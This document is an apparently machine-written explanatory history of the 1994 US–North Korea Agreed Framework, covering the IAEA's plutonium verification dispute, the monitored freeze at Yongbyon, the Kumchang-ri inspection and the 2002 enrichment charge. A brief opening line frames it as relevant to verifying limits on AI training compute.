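# The 1994 US–North Korea Agreed Framework and the verification of AI agreements

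## 1985–1994: the plutonium dispute and the agreement that paused it

The Agreed Framework was a political agreement that the United States and North Korea signed in Geneva on 21 October 1994. North Korea promised to freeze and later dismantle the reactors and related plants that could give it plutonium for nuclear weapons. The United States promised fuel oil, two modern power reactors and better relations. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, monitored the freeze until the end of 2002. The deal collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of secretly pursuing another way to make bomb material. Historians and former officials still argue about whether it failed. Writers on AI governance have since drawn on the case and the wider nuclear record to ask whether anyone could verify limits on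 the computing power used to train AI models.

### How Yongbyon made plutonium

A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains less than one per cent uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction in a weapon. Enrichment raises that share, usually in centrifuges, and needs no reactor. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature, so a state has to make it in a reactor, where some of the uranium in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. Operators then remove the used fuel and reprocess it, which means dissolving it and chemically separating the plutonium.

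North Korea's known programme relied on plutonium. Its one working production reactor, at the Yongbyon nuclear centre about 100 kilometres north of Pyongyang, started up in 1986. It is usually called the "5-megawatt" reactor after its electrical output, but it produced about 25 megawatts of heat. It used graphite to slow the neutrons and carbon dioxide to cool the core, a design that Britain and France developed in the 1950s to make both weapons plutonium and electricity. The reactor ran on natural uranium, so North Korea did not need enrichment to fuel it.

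David Albright (1994), in *North Korean Plutonium Production*, estimated the reactor's output with a simple formula:

annual plutonium in kilograms = P × C × 365 × 0.0009

P is the heat output in megawatts, and C is the fraction of full output that the reactor achieves over a year. The last number is the kilograms of plutonium produced per megawatt-day of heat. At 25 megawatts and 80 per cent of capacity, the result is 6.6 kilograms a year. Albright thought 80 per cent was probably the limit for this reactor. For his projections he used 60 per cent, or about 5 kilograms a year, which he estimated was roughly enough for one weapon.

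The two reactors under construction would have increased North Korea's plutonium production more than tenfold, by either of two sets of projections. Albright expected the 50-megawatt reactor at Yongbyon to produce 40 to 53 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year. He estimated that the 200-megawatt reactor at Taechon could produce 140 to 180 kilograms a year if run for weapons, but thought it was more likely meant for electricity, in which case it would produce 90 to 120 kilograms of lower-grade plutonium. Siegfried Hecker (2005), in *Technical summary of DPRK nuclear program*, gave about 6 kilograms a year for the existing reactor, 56 for the 50-megawatt reactor and 220 for the 200-megawatt reactor.

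### What North Korea had to declare

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in December 1985, under Soviet pressure. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and must conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. North Korea had eighteen months to do so, but it missed that deadline and the eighteen-month extension that followed, according to the History News Network's *The History of the 1994 Agreed Framework* (2006), and its agreement came into force only on 10 April 1992.

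The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) includes the full text of the safeguards agreement. North Korea accepted safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful nuclear activities, wherever it was. It agreed to keep accounts of that material and to send the agency an initial report listing all of it. Inspectors could then check the report against their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to detect any unrecorded movement between visits. The stated aim was "timely detection" of any diversion of significant quantities.

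Verification therefore started from the state's own declaration. If the IAEA judged the information it received inadequate, Article 73 let it request a special inspection, which could include places outside the routine list. The IAEA could not force entry, but if a state refused, its Board of Governors could report the state to the United Nations Security Council.

### The 1992 discrepancy

The initial report arrived on 4 May 1992. It listed an unfinished plant called the Radiochemical Laboratory, 180 metres long and six storeys high. Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, visited that month and recognised it as a reprocessing plant. North Korean officials said that they had run it once, in 1990, and had separated roughly 100 grams of plutonium, far too little for a bomb, from a few damaged fuel rods. They said that nearly all of the reactor's original fuel was still in the core.

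Inspectors took samples of the declared plutonium and of the waste. They also wiped surfaces inside the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where workers handle freshly purified plutonium. Laboratories could date those traces, because plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of 13.2 years and reprocessing removes the americium, which sets the clock to zero. If a trace holds x grams of americium-241 and y grams of plutonium-241, its age in years is

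t = (1 / 0.053) × ln((x + y) / y)

Ten parts of americium to ninety parts of plutonium-241, for instance, would mean that the plutonium had been separated about two years earlier. If North Korea had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, the measurements should have pointed to one date, but the IAEA's results, as Albright reported them, were consistent with separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

The plutonium and waste samples also differed in the share of their plutonium that was plutonium-240. That share grows the longer fuel stays in a reactor, so it should be the same in plutonium and waste from the same batch of fuel. In an IAEA briefing to the Security Council (1993), Blix compared the samples to "two gloves which don't match". The mismatch meant that each sample had a counterpart from the same fuel that was still missing.

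The samples could not show how much plutonium North Korea had separated. A speck from a ten-gram batch has the same isotope ratio as one from a ten-kilogram batch, and Blix told the Council that the analysis could not establish whether the amount was "grams or kilograms". Inspectors considered two explanations. North Korea might have reprocessed more fuel from a small Soviet-supplied research reactor than it admitted, which would add a few tens of grams at most. Or it might have removed much more fuel from the 5-megawatt reactor, which could mean several kilograms.

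North Korea replied that old waste from a 1975 laboratory experiment had mixed with newer waste, and that the IAEA had misjudged how unevenly the reactor irradiated its fuel. It produced few operating records to support this. Some American and IAEA officials thought the account could explain a few of the anomalies, but not the glove-box results. Cleaning solvents might have skewed those results by removing one element faster than the other, but samples from nearby surfaces that solvents had never touched showed the same pattern.

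The famous kilogram estimates of North Korea's plutonium also assumed that the country had changed the reactor's fuel during a shutdown in 1989, which nobody had proved. American intelligence knew that the shutdown had lasted about 70 days. Albright calculated that this was long enough to unload between half and all of the core, or 25 to 50 tonnes of fuel. The isotope ratios implied a little under 0.3 kilograms of plutonium per tonne, so that much fuel would have contained 7 to 14 kilograms. Losses in reprocessing would have left 6 to 13, enough for one or perhaps two weapons. According to the *NRDC Nuclear Notebook*, the State Department estimated 6 to 8 kilograms, and the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated 8 to 9.

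Later accounts sometimes omit that condition. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (Peh and Park, 2026) attributes the range of 7 to 14 kilograms to IAEA officials and treats it as plutonium already separated. The Albright article it cites gives the range as his own estimate of the plutonium in the fuel, if North Korea had removed that fuel. There was strong evidence that the declaration was wrong, but much weaker evidence that North Korea had hidden enough plutonium for a bomb.

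### Two waste sites and a withdrawal

Reprocessing waste could have settled how much plutonium North Korea had separated. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, as Blix pointed out, but separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. In the autumn of 1992 the United States gave the IAEA satellite photographs of two places at Yongbyon that looked like waste stores and that North Korea had not declared. One was an outdoor site, since covered with earth and planted with trees, whose layout resembled a waste facility near Baghdad. The other was a building close to the Radiochemical Laboratory. Early pictures showed two storeys, and trenches that might have held pipes from the laboratory. In later pictures, banked-up soil hid the lower storey. Inspectors had walked through the building in September, before they received the pictures, and had seen one floor with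 some military equipment on it.

The agency first asked for an informal visit. On 9 February 1993 it formally requested a special inspection, which it had never before demanded at an undeclared site. North Korea refused, saying that both sites were military and objecting that the IAEA was relying on a third party's intelligence. Blix replied that calling a site military could not exempt it when there was good reason to think it relevant, and he offered to discuss ways to protect legitimate secrets. The Board backed him on 25 February. On 12 March North Korea gave the three months' notice required to withdraw from the NPT, and on 1 April the Board found it in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council.

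Peh and Park count this as a success, because the IAEA existed to detect violations and it detected one. That is fair, but the detection depended on North Korea letting inspectors into the plant where the traces were. The leads to the undeclared sites came from American satellites, and the agency could not determine what was inside those sites because its inspectors were not let in.

Talks with the United States led North Korea to suspend its withdrawal on 11 June 1993, one day before it would have taken effect. North Korea then claimed a "unique status", partly outside the treaty, that required it to give the IAEA only enough access to show that nothing had been diverted since February 1993. The agency rejected this. By December Blix had reported that safeguards no longer gave meaningful assurance even about the declared facilities. When inspectors returned in March 1994, they found a second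 reprocessing line close to completion.

### The fuel rods and Jimmy Carter

The reactor core was the other place to look for the missing history. Rods that had been there since 1986 would have absorbed more radiation than rods loaded in 1989. But irradiation is also several times higher at the centre of the core than at the edge, so a measurement means little unless the inspector knows where the rod sat. The IAEA had been asking since February 1993 to be present at the next refuelling, and to select and set aside a few hundred rods from known positions.

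On 12 May 1994 North Korea told the IAEA that it had already begun unloading the reactor's fuel rods. It let inspectors watch the rest of the unloading but would not let them select rods for testing. It offered samples from the storage pond instead, but by then inspectors could not have told where each rod had been in the reactor. Officials had expected the unloading to take at least two months, but North Korea used a new machine and worked around the clock, finishing in about five weeks. By early June it was too late to select the rods. The IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement Between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1994) called the result "irreversible". The unloaded fuel also contained an estimated 25 kilograms of plutonium, give or take 8, enough for four or five weapons if North Korea reprocessed it.

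The United States broke off talks and sought sanctions at the United Nations, while the Pentagon drew up options to send 50,000 or more extra troops. North Korea quit the IAEA on 13 June, though its safeguards agreement remained in force. Former American president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang as a private citizen, with the White House's acquiescence, and obtained an offer from Kim Il Sung, North Korea's leader, to freeze the programme and keep the inspectors at Yongbyon. Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, later credited Carter with a key role. In his *Press Briefing by Ambassador Robert Gallucci* (1994), he also maintained that the votes for sanctions had been coming together, whereas Albright described an administration still struggling with Chinese and Japanese opposition.

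Washington then added a demand that North Korea leave the reactor shut down as part of any freeze, and North Korea agreed. Kim Il Sung died on 8 July, but negotiators resumed talks in August and signed the Agreed Framework in October.

### The terms

Atomic Archive's *Agreed Framework* (1994) reproduces the text, which is barely two pages long. Its main obligations were these:

| Party | Obligation | Quantity or date |
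|---|---|---|
| United States | Arrange light-water reactors, a type less suited to making weapons plutonium, through an international consortium | About 2,000 megawatts in total; target date 2003 |
| United States | Make best efforts to secure the supply contract | Within six months |
| United States | Arrange heavy fuel oil until the first new reactor is complete | Deliveries to begin within three months and reach 500,000 tons a year |
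| United States | Give formal assurances against the threat or use of nuclear weapons | No date |
| North Korea | Freeze its graphite-moderated reactors and related facilities, under IAEA monitoring | Within one month |
| North Korea | Dismantle them | Complete when the light-water project is complete |
| North Korea | Forgo reprocessing of the 5-megawatt reactor's spent fuel, and cooperate on its storage and disposal | Storage during construction of the new reactors |
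| North Korea | Remain in the NPT and come into full compliance with its safeguards agreement | Full compliance after a "significant portion" of the light-water project, before delivery of key nuclear components |
| North Korea | Take steps to implement the North–South denuclearisation declaration, and hold talks with South Korea | No date |
| Both | Reduce barriers to trade and investment | Within three months |
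| Both | Open liaison offices, and later exchange ambassadors | As talks progress |

Reporters asked Gallucci whether North Korea had blackmailed the world into paying for what it was already obliged to do. He conceded that it was already obliged to allow the inspections. But the NPT does not forbid members from making or separating plutonium, as long as inspectors can account for it. The freeze and the dismantling went beyond the treaty, and Gallucci saw the reactors, worth about $4 billion, as payment for those two steps.

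The word "enrichment" does not appear in the Agreed Framework. The text freezes "graphite-moderated reactors and related facilities" and identifies only one plant individually, the 5-megawatt reactor. The talking points that American officials used to explain the deal give a fuller list, which includes the reprocessing plant and the two unfinished reactors, but they don't use the word either. North Korea's safeguards agreement would have required it to declare any enriched uranium, but would not have banned enrichment.

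The ban entered the Agreed Framework through a requirement that North Korea implement its 1992 joint declaration with the South. Article 3 of the declaration, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Declaration of South and North Korea* (1992), bars both Koreas from possessing "nuclear reprocessing and uranium enrichment facilities". Article 4 provides for inspections, but only of subjects that one side chooses and both sides agree on, under procedures that a joint commission had still to settle. Talks on implementing the declaration had already stalled in 1992. Early in 1995 Gallucci told the House International Relations Committee's hearing *North Korean Military and Nuclear Proliferation Threat* that North Korea had taken no steps towards the promised dialogue with the South. A secret enrichment plant would have violated the declaration, but the declaration gave inspectors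 no right to look for one.

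## 1994–2002: what inspectors could and could not check during the freeze

### The monitoring at Yongbyon

The IAEA did not sign the Agreed Framework. Its authority to monitor the freeze came from the United Nations Security Council, which on 4 November 1994 asked it to take all the steps the deal made necessary, according to extracts the IAEA has published. Inspectors arrived on 23 November. Within five days they had confirmed that the 5-megawatt reactor, the fuel fabrication plant and the reprocessing plant had shut down, and that construction of the two larger reactors had stopped. Two or three inspectors then stayed at Yongbyon continuously until the end of 2002.

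The fullest account of the inspectors' work is *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. The inspectors relied mainly on tamper-indicating seals, which they fixed to equipment throughout the frozen plants and checked often. They also used video cameras. Where North Korea would not allow a seal, they inspected at twenty minutes' to an hour's notice. They photographed the unfinished reactors at the start, then returned a few times a year to compare them with the photographs. North Korea also agreed to carry out maintenance, and to move nuclear material or equipment, only under IAEA observation or by arrangement with the agency.

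These methods suited the main task of confirming that known plants were idle. In 1998 the IAEA was confident that operation and construction had stopped at all five facilities. When North Korea began cutting the seals in 2002, on-site inspectors could not stop it, but they detected it promptly. They reported the cutting at the reactor on 21 December and over the next three days recorded the same at the fuel pond, the fuel plant and the reprocessing plant, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002).

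Monitoring was less complete at the reprocessing plant. North Korea wanted to keep the plant in working order in case the deal collapsed, so each month it briefly ran the mixer-settlers, the machines that separate plutonium from uranium and fission products. Inspectors watched these runs but could not be sure that there were no others. North Korea eventually agreed to let the IAEA put sensors on the motors from October 1998, to show when they ran and for how long.

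The graphite for the unfinished reactors was harder to account for, and the IAEA could not rule out a hidden stock. North Korea said it had made only about half the blocks for the 50-megawatt reactor and none for the 200-megawatt one, because it had stopped production in July 1993. The US Defense Secretary had expected the 50-megawatt reactor to be finished in 1995, and on that schedule all its blocks should already have existed. North Korea produced some more blocks in January 1998 but refused to let inspectors test whether any of the graphite was pure enough for a reactor.

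Many of these disputes came from one legal disagreement. The IAEA held that the 1992 safeguards agreement was still binding and that monitoring the freeze was part of it. North Korea said it accepted inspectors at the frozen plants only because of the Agreed Framework. It therefore tolerated measures that showed the plants were idle, but refused most measures that would have helped inspectors work out what the plants had done before 1994.

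### Canning the fuel

The most dangerous material under the freeze was the fuel that North Korea had unloaded from the reactor in 1994. The 8,017 rods sat in a storage pond, and their magnesium-alloy casing corroded easily. Operators normally reprocess such fuel soon after it leaves the reactor, so the corrosion gave North Korea a practical argument for reprocessing, which the deal forbade.

American teams began sealing the rods into canisters in April 1996. Two years later, when 97 per cent of them were in cans under IAEA seal, North Korea suspended the work. *N. Korea Warns On Nuclear Freeze Halts DOE Cleanup at Yongbyon* (Diamond 1998) reported North Korea's complaint that Washington had not eased sanctions and had fallen behind schedule on the reactors and fuel oil. In June 1998 North Korea told the IAEA that the remaining rods were corroding and that it would have to can or reprocess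 them. It also proposed to move 8,000 fresh rods, a full load, into the reactor building for "maintenance". The IAEA replied that this was incompatible with the freeze. The canning ended in January 2001, according to *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Moon 2003), a study by a South Korean diplomat at an American weapons laboratory.

Canning secured the fuel, but inspectors did not establish how much plutonium it contained. They made a basic radiation check to confirm that each rod was used fuel from the reactor. The IAEA had planned to measure the plutonium and certain fission products as the rods went into the cans, when this would have been easiest, but North Korea called the measurements premature. North Korea did not have to send the rods abroad until late in the light-water reactor project, and they were still at Yongbyon when the inspectors left.

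### The postponed inspections

Inspectors could not establish how much plutonium North Korea had produced before the freeze, the question that had started the crisis in 1992. The Agreed Framework postponed the inspections that might have settled it until a "significant portion" of the light-water reactor project was complete. A later supply agreement defined that portion as, roughly, the first reactor's containment structure, turbine and auxiliary buildings.

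American officials had expected the checks to begin in about 1999. But the project broke ground only in August 1997, and by Moon's account the delivery of key components had slipped to mid-2005. The clause also left too little time for the checks. The prime contractor calculated that there would be two to three months between installing the turbine generator and delivering the nuclear components, but the IAEA thought it needed three to four years to verify North Korea's declaration. Unless North Korea let inspectors start early, the half-built reactor could not have been completed until they finished.

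North Korea did not let inspectors start early. In November 2001 it declined the first steps the IAEA proposed, citing delays to the reactors as its main reason. It agreed only to what the IAEA called "a visit, not an inspection" at a laboratory that produced isotopes.

Meanwhile the evidence was deteriorating. Inspectors could measure the total plutonium in the rods at any time, but the fission products that reveal how long a rod spent in the reactor are short-lived. Once they had decayed, laboratories would have to cut up corroded, radioactive rods to learn the same thing, probably after shipping them abroad. The liquid waste at the reprocessing plant also held evidence of how the plant had been used, but its tanks were connected to pipes that inspectors could not reach, so seals and cameras could not show whether anyone was draining or diluting it. The IAEA repeatedly asked to install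 instruments to track the liquid's level and density, and North Korea refused every time. From 1995 the agency warned that any chance of verifying the declaration "might be lost".

Critics of the deal had said from the start that the delay rewarded North Korea for breaking its obligations. American officials told GAO that they would have preferred earlier inspections but that North Korea would not agree to them. They also thought the sequence protected the United States, because North Korea would be left with the "empty shells" of two reactors if it refused to account for its past. A State Department spokesman repeated the argument in 1998 (*State Dept Daily Briefing 071598*), citing a "flat prohibition" on supplying key components until North Korea had cleared up the discrepancy.

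That argument explains why Washington could wait for an answer, but not why the deal let the evidence decay in the meantime. The negotiators could have accepted the delay and still required North Korea to let inspectors measure the rods during canning and put instruments on the waste tanks. The Agreed Framework obliged North Korea to give "full cooperation" in monitoring the freeze, but neither it nor the agreements that followed mentioned preserving information. American officials maintained that the duty was implicit. North Korea disagreed, and GAO concluded that the vague timetable gave it grounds to do so.

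### Kumchang-ri

During the freeze, the IAEA had no right to follow up a suspicion about a site North Korea had not declared, because the Agreed Framework did not yet require North Korea to accept special inspections. Carlson (2020), a former head of Australia's safeguards office, writes in *IAEA Safeguards in North Korea* that the negotiators had an understanding, which they left out of the text, that North Korea would build no more nuclear facilities during the freeze. From 1996 the IAEA also inspected smaller declared facilities outside the freeze, including some of the roughly 30 locations around the country that held small amounts of nuclear material. Its reach was therefore slightly wider than Carlson describes, since he writes that it had no authority to verify anything away from Yongbyon and the Taechon reactor.

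In 1998 American officials became suspicious of a huge excavation at Kumchang-ri, in the hills north-west of Yongbyon. *Kumchangni*, a page by the Federation of American Scientists, lists the grounds for suspicion reported at the time: a cavern of some 400,000 cubic metres, large enough for a 200-megawatt reactor, with high-voltage wire, a dam and a heavy military guard. A South Korean opposition politician claimed that the site would hold reactors and a reprocessing plant, and that North Korea would soon be making enough plutonium for eight to ten weapons a year. In *North Korea's Underground Construction*, Quinones, a former North Korea desk officer at the State Department, was sceptical. He thought American intelligence officials had leaked the story to influence policy, and pointed out that North Korea put all sorts of things underground. He urged the United States to demand an inspection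 before drawing conclusions.

The IAEA could not carry out an inspection, so the United States had to negotiate its own access. Talks in Pyongyang in November 1998 failed. North Korea said that the site served national security and was not nuclear, and asked for $300 million to let the Americans see it. By January its negotiator was suggesting that Washington could offer "political, economic benefit in other form", according to the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 25 January 1999* (1999). Congress had made the fuel oil money conditional on the president certifying that North Korea was doing no nuclear work outside the deal. The two sides reached an agreement on 16 March 1999, after a fourth round of talks that lasted more than two weeks. North Korea would admit an American team in May and allow further visits, and the United States would sponsor a project to grow more potatoes.

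Sources disagree on whether the United States also paid for the inspection in food. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Reach Agreement On Suspect Site Inspection* cites press reports that the United States confidentially promised 500,000 tons. American officials denied this and said they gave food only on humanitarian grounds. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* treats the food as a substitute for the cash North Korea had asked for, and puts the later deliveries at 600,000 tons, worth about $300 million. That value matches North Korea's asking price, which suggests a purchase. However, the United States had already pledged 500,000 tons in 1998, so large shipments do not prove one.

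A team of fourteen Americans visited the site from 20 to 22 May 1999. They crossed the tunnels several times by routes they chose themselves, measured and filmed every underground area of the main complex, and photographed buildings on the surface. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999) reproduces much of the State Department's report. The team found a large, nearly complete excavation, mostly bare rock, with no sign that anyone had installed equipment or tried to hide part of it. The State Department concluded that the site contained neither a reactor nor a reprocessing plant, finished or unfinished. It judged the layout unsuitable for a plutonium reactor and poor for reprocessing, though North Korea could adapt it with "substantial modifications". The State Department (2000) announced that a second team visited in May 2000 and found nothing changed.

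The visits were good evidence about the condition of the tunnels. North Korea had six months' warning between the first talks and the first visit, but it could hardly have removed a reactor and left untouched rock behind. The shape and size of the chambers were also useful evidence, because North Korea could not easily disguise them. The visits were weaker evidence about the site's purpose, because tunnels still under excavation will be empty whatever their owner plans to put in them. The right to return mattered for this reason, and because the State Department limited its finding to what was true "at present".

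The same procedure would have been less effective against a small workshop. North Korea could have moved portable machines during months of bargaining, and the State Department's list of activities did not include sampling for traces of nuclear material. A visit to one site also gives no information about other sites. At Kumchang-ri, the United States used much of a year and a good deal of political capital on an empty underground site. *Verifying the Agreed Framework* (May, Braun and colleagues, 2001), written by specialists from weapons laboratories and Stanford, called this case a "false positive" and warned that such mistakes could damage the credibility of both the United States and the IAEA.

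### Reactors and centrifuges

Even perfect monitoring of the five frozen facilities would not have detected uranium enrichment, because all five were part of the plutonium route. The freeze did not cover the two uranium mines and two mills that North Korea had declared, so the country could have sent uranium from the mills to a centrifuge plant elsewhere without breaking a seal or passing a camera at Yongbyon.

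A centrifuge plant is also harder to find than a reactor. The 5-megawatt reactor released heat into its surroundings whenever it ran. Its spent fuel was intensely radioactive and needed shielding, a pond and a large chemical plant. May and colleagues judged that the United States could monitor reactor operations and facility construction from outside North Korea, and could estimate the resulting plutonium. They also expected spy satellites to recognise plants for handling spent fuel, unless North Korea built them underground.

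Centrifuges spin uranium gas in rows of narrow tubes. This involves no chain reaction, so it produces no reactor heat or used fuel, and the machines can fit in an ordinary industrial building. Minute particles of uranium with an altered share of uranium-235 settle on surfaces, and inspectors can collect them with a swipe, but only if they are already in or near the right building. In late 2003, a year after the US accusation, Moon wrote that even the location of the enrichment programme was "largely a matter of conjecture" and listed four suspected sites.

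### What wider access would have changed

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a Model Additional Protocol, which states can add to their safeguards agreements. It was part of an effort to detect undeclared activity. GAO explained in a companion report that this effort began in response to Iraq's secret weapons programme. The IAEA gave North Korea a copy of the protocol in 1998, when North Korea was refusing even routine swipe samples at the facilities outside the freeze.

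| | Monitoring of the freeze | Safeguards agreement in full force | Additional Protocol as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state declares | Equipment and components for the frozen plants | All nuclear material, and the facilities that hold it | Also uranium mines, the manufacture of centrifuge parts, and every building on a nuclear site |
| Where inspectors can go | Agreed buildings at five facilities | Declared facilities, and other places by special inspection | Also any building on a nuclear site, normally at a day's notice or less, and other locations to take environmental samples |
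| What they can measure | Whether plants are idle and seals intact, with a basic check of the used fuel | Amounts and composition of nuclear material | Also traces of undeclared work at a wider range of places |

If North Korea had honoured its ordinary safeguards agreement, inspectors could have resolved much of its plutonium history. The agreement already covered the rods, the waste tanks and, through special inspections, the two suspected waste sites. South Africa, which had built and dismantled six nuclear weapons, did cooperate. After it opened its records and sites, the IAEA needed about two years to verify its past activities, by Moon's account. May and colleagues expected that inspectors with full access to North Korea could identify its past activities with reasonable confidence, but might never determine the exact number of kilograms of plutonium. Apart from that technical limit,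 the gaps in what inspectors could establish came from North Korea's refusals and from an American decision to tolerate them for the sake of the freeze.

An Additional Protocol would have helped most with the smaller disputes at Yongbyon and with the early stages of enrichment. North Korea let inspectors into some support buildings at the frozen plants only case by case, whereas the protocol would have given them a right to enter. North Korea would also have had to report on its mines and any manufacture of centrifuge parts, giving the IAEA more figures and locations to check against other information. A government determined to hide a plant could still have left it out of the declaration. The protocol does not let inspectors search a country at will, and they need some reason to ask about a particular building.

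Intelligence would therefore have remained necessary for finding hidden sites. American satellites had supplied the leads to the waste stores in 1992, and American suspicions drew attention to Kumchang-ri. May and colleagues thought that finding undeclared facilities required satellite monitoring and other outside information, as well as broader sampling and easier access. Access rights could have made checking a lead faster and cheaper. At Kumchang-ri, an established right of entry might have replaced months of bargaining with a short argument about procedure, provided that North Korea respected that right, which it had not done in 1993.

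Later writers disagree about how much of this a negotiator should insist on at the start. Carlson thinks any new agreement with North Korea must at least include a declaration of all enrichment and reprocessing plants, and expects a deal without one to be short-lived. Panda and Dalton (2021), in *North Korea and the Proof of Nuclear Adherence*, would start with particular buildings or materials and widen access as trust grew, because demanding a full declaration could make the talks fail early. The 1994 negotiators took a similar gradual approach. It kept the plutonium plants shut for eight years, but inspectors had not yet gained wider access when the dispute over enrichment began.

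## 2002 onward: the enrichment charge, the collapse and the dispute over what failed

### Evidence of a centrifuge programme

In the summer of 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded that North Korea had a secret programme to enrich uranium. They had tracked its purchases of parts and materials but had not found a working plant.

The earliest evidence pointed to Pakistan, where A. Q. Khan ran the main enrichment laboratory. In *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex*, Hecker (2010) thought North Korea had started work on enrichment in the 1970s or 1980s but sped it up only after dealing with Khan in the 1990s. He cited research by Albright and Paul Brannan showing that North Korean specialists trained at Khan's laboratory and that North Korea bought equipment through Chinese companies.

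*The United States, North Korea, and the End of the Agreed Framework* (Pollack, 2003) sets out what Washington knew at the time. A 1999 Department of Energy document placed North Korea in the early stages of an enrichment effort with Pakistan, apparently on a pilot scale. By 2001 North Korea was seeking large quantities of centrifuge materials. It had also obtained equipment suitable for feeding uranium gas into centrifuges and drawing it off. In November 2002 the CIA told Congress that North Korea was building a plant that could make enough uranium for two or more weapons a year, perhaps by the middle of the decade.

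Other officials gave more alarming estimates. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Beyond the Agreed Framework* cited reports that some officials expected up to six weapons' worth a year, possibly starting in January 2004. In March 2003 James Kelly, the assistant secretary of state for East Asia, told senators that the uranium programme was probably "months, not years" behind the plutonium one, but he gave no data to support this.

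Pollack reports calculations by the physicist Richard Garwin that show how long it could take to get from purchases to a bomb. Garwin calculated that 1,300 high-performance centrifuges would need about three years to produce the 60 kilograms of enriched uranium for one simple gun-type weapon. North Korea's machines may have worked at only a third of that rate, so the same number would have needed nine years. An implosion weapon needs somewhat less than half as much uranium, but making two a year would still take roughly 3,000 high-performance centrifuges.

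Pollack also considered the possibility that North Korea wanted to make fuel for the promised light-water reactors, which needed enriched uranium, because the supply contract guaranteed only the first load. But North Korea was obliged to declare an enrichment plant, and its secrecy counts against this explanation. The purchases were good evidence that it was trying to enrich uranium on a large scale, but they could not show whether it had assembled the parts, or where.

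### What Kang said in Pyongyang

Kelly visited Pyongyang from 3 to 5 October 2002. He said the United States knew about the programme and would not improve relations until North Korea dismantled it. A vice foreign minister angrily denied the charge. The next day his superior, Kang Sok Ju, gave a reply that the two governments have disputed ever since.

The American version became public on 16 October. PBS (2002) quoted the State Department's spokesman as saying that North Korean officials "acknowledged that they have such a program". In the Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea Discloses Secret Nuclear Arms Program*, officials quoted Kang as saying, "We have a nuclear weapons program and more."

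Participants later described a less direct reply. In a 2010 letter to The Korea Times, *North Korea Has Uranium Enrichment Program*, one conceded that Kang had never explicitly said the programme existed. In *Off the Record on HEU* (2007), Tong Kim, the American delegation's interpreter, based his conclusion on "the totality of Kang's statements" and on the sudden change in attitude from the day before. He and two colleagues who followed Kang in both Korean and English took the reply as an admission.

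In its official statement, carried in the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 25 October 2002* (2002), North Korea said it had told Kelly it was "entitled to possess" nuclear weapons and anything more powerful. According to Tong Kim, the Korean text was closer to "bound to have something more powerful than that", where "that" meant the enrichment programme. Selig Harrison's *Did North Korea Cheat?* reports the North Korean foreign minister's account that Kang was being deliberately ambiguous.

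In November 2002 a North Korean broadcast seemed to announce that the country already had nuclear weapons. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Sorting out conflicting reports of North Korean intentions* (2002) explained that the Korean phrases for having a nuclear weapon and having a right to one differed by one syllable, and that the announcer's accent may have caused the confusion.

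Accounts also differ on whether Kelly produced any proof. Kerr (2002), in *North Korea Admits Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, reported that Kelly confronted Kang with intelligence data. Tong Kim and another member of the delegation, Pritchard (2003), said that the Americans presented no evidence. Tong Kim's testimony and North Korea's shifting versions make some kind of admission likely. But he recalled no discussion of how far the programme had progressed, so even a clear admission would not have shown that an enrichment plant existed.

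### The plant at Yongbyon

By 2007 American officials were indicating that they did not know the programme's scope or how far it had developed. Some critics accused the Bush administration of inventing the charge. Tong Kim replied that Kelly had accused North Korea of pursuing enrichment, not of producing uranium for weapons, and that North Korea still had to explain what it had done with the equipment it had bought.

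North Korea announced in September 2009 that it had succeeded in enriching uranium. On 12 November 2010 it showed Hecker and two Stanford colleagues a hall at Yongbyon with what its engineers said were 2,000 centrifuges. They put the plant's capacity at 8,000 separative work units a year, the standard measure of enrichment effort, and said it was making low-enriched fuel for a new reactor. Hecker could not confirm that the machines were running. He calculated that North Korea could reconfigure them to make up to 40 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year. The design was also consistent with the Pakistani connection. In *Disabling North Korea's Uranium Enrichment Program*, Albright and Brannan (2011) thought North Korea had copied the P2, a Pakistani centrifuge more advanced than the one Iran had installed in large numbers.

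The visit confirmed that North Korea had a serious enrichment programme, but it did not confirm the CIA's prediction that a plant would be built by the middle of the decade. Hecker had been in the same building in February 2008, when it was a workshop for reactor fuel, and his hosts said work on the centrifuge hall had begun in April 2009. Installing so many machines in nineteen months suggests years of earlier work somewhere else. Nobody outside North Korea had detected the plant, although it stood in the middle of a site that satellites had watched for decades.

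### The collapse

The Agreed Framework fell apart within about three months of Kelly's visit. The Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), the American-led consortium responsible for the oil and the reactors, stopped the oil first. These dates come mainly from Pollack and the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
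| November 2002 | KEDO suspends fuel oil shipments |
| 12 December 2002 | North Korea announces that it will restart the frozen plants |
| 21–24 December 2002 | North Korea removes the IAEA's seals and disables its cameras |
| 27 December 2002 | North Korea announces that it will expel the inspectors, who leave on 31 December |
| 10 January 2003 | North Korea announces its withdrawal from the NPT, effective the next day |
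| By the end of June 2003 | North Korea finishes reprocessing the stored rods, which contained an estimated 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium |
| 1 December 2003 | KEDO suspends construction of the light-water reactors, a project it ends in May 2006 |
| 9 October 2006 | North Korea tests a nuclear device, using plutonium from the stored rods |

North Korea justified the one-day notice by counting the time that had run before it suspended its first withdrawal in 1993.

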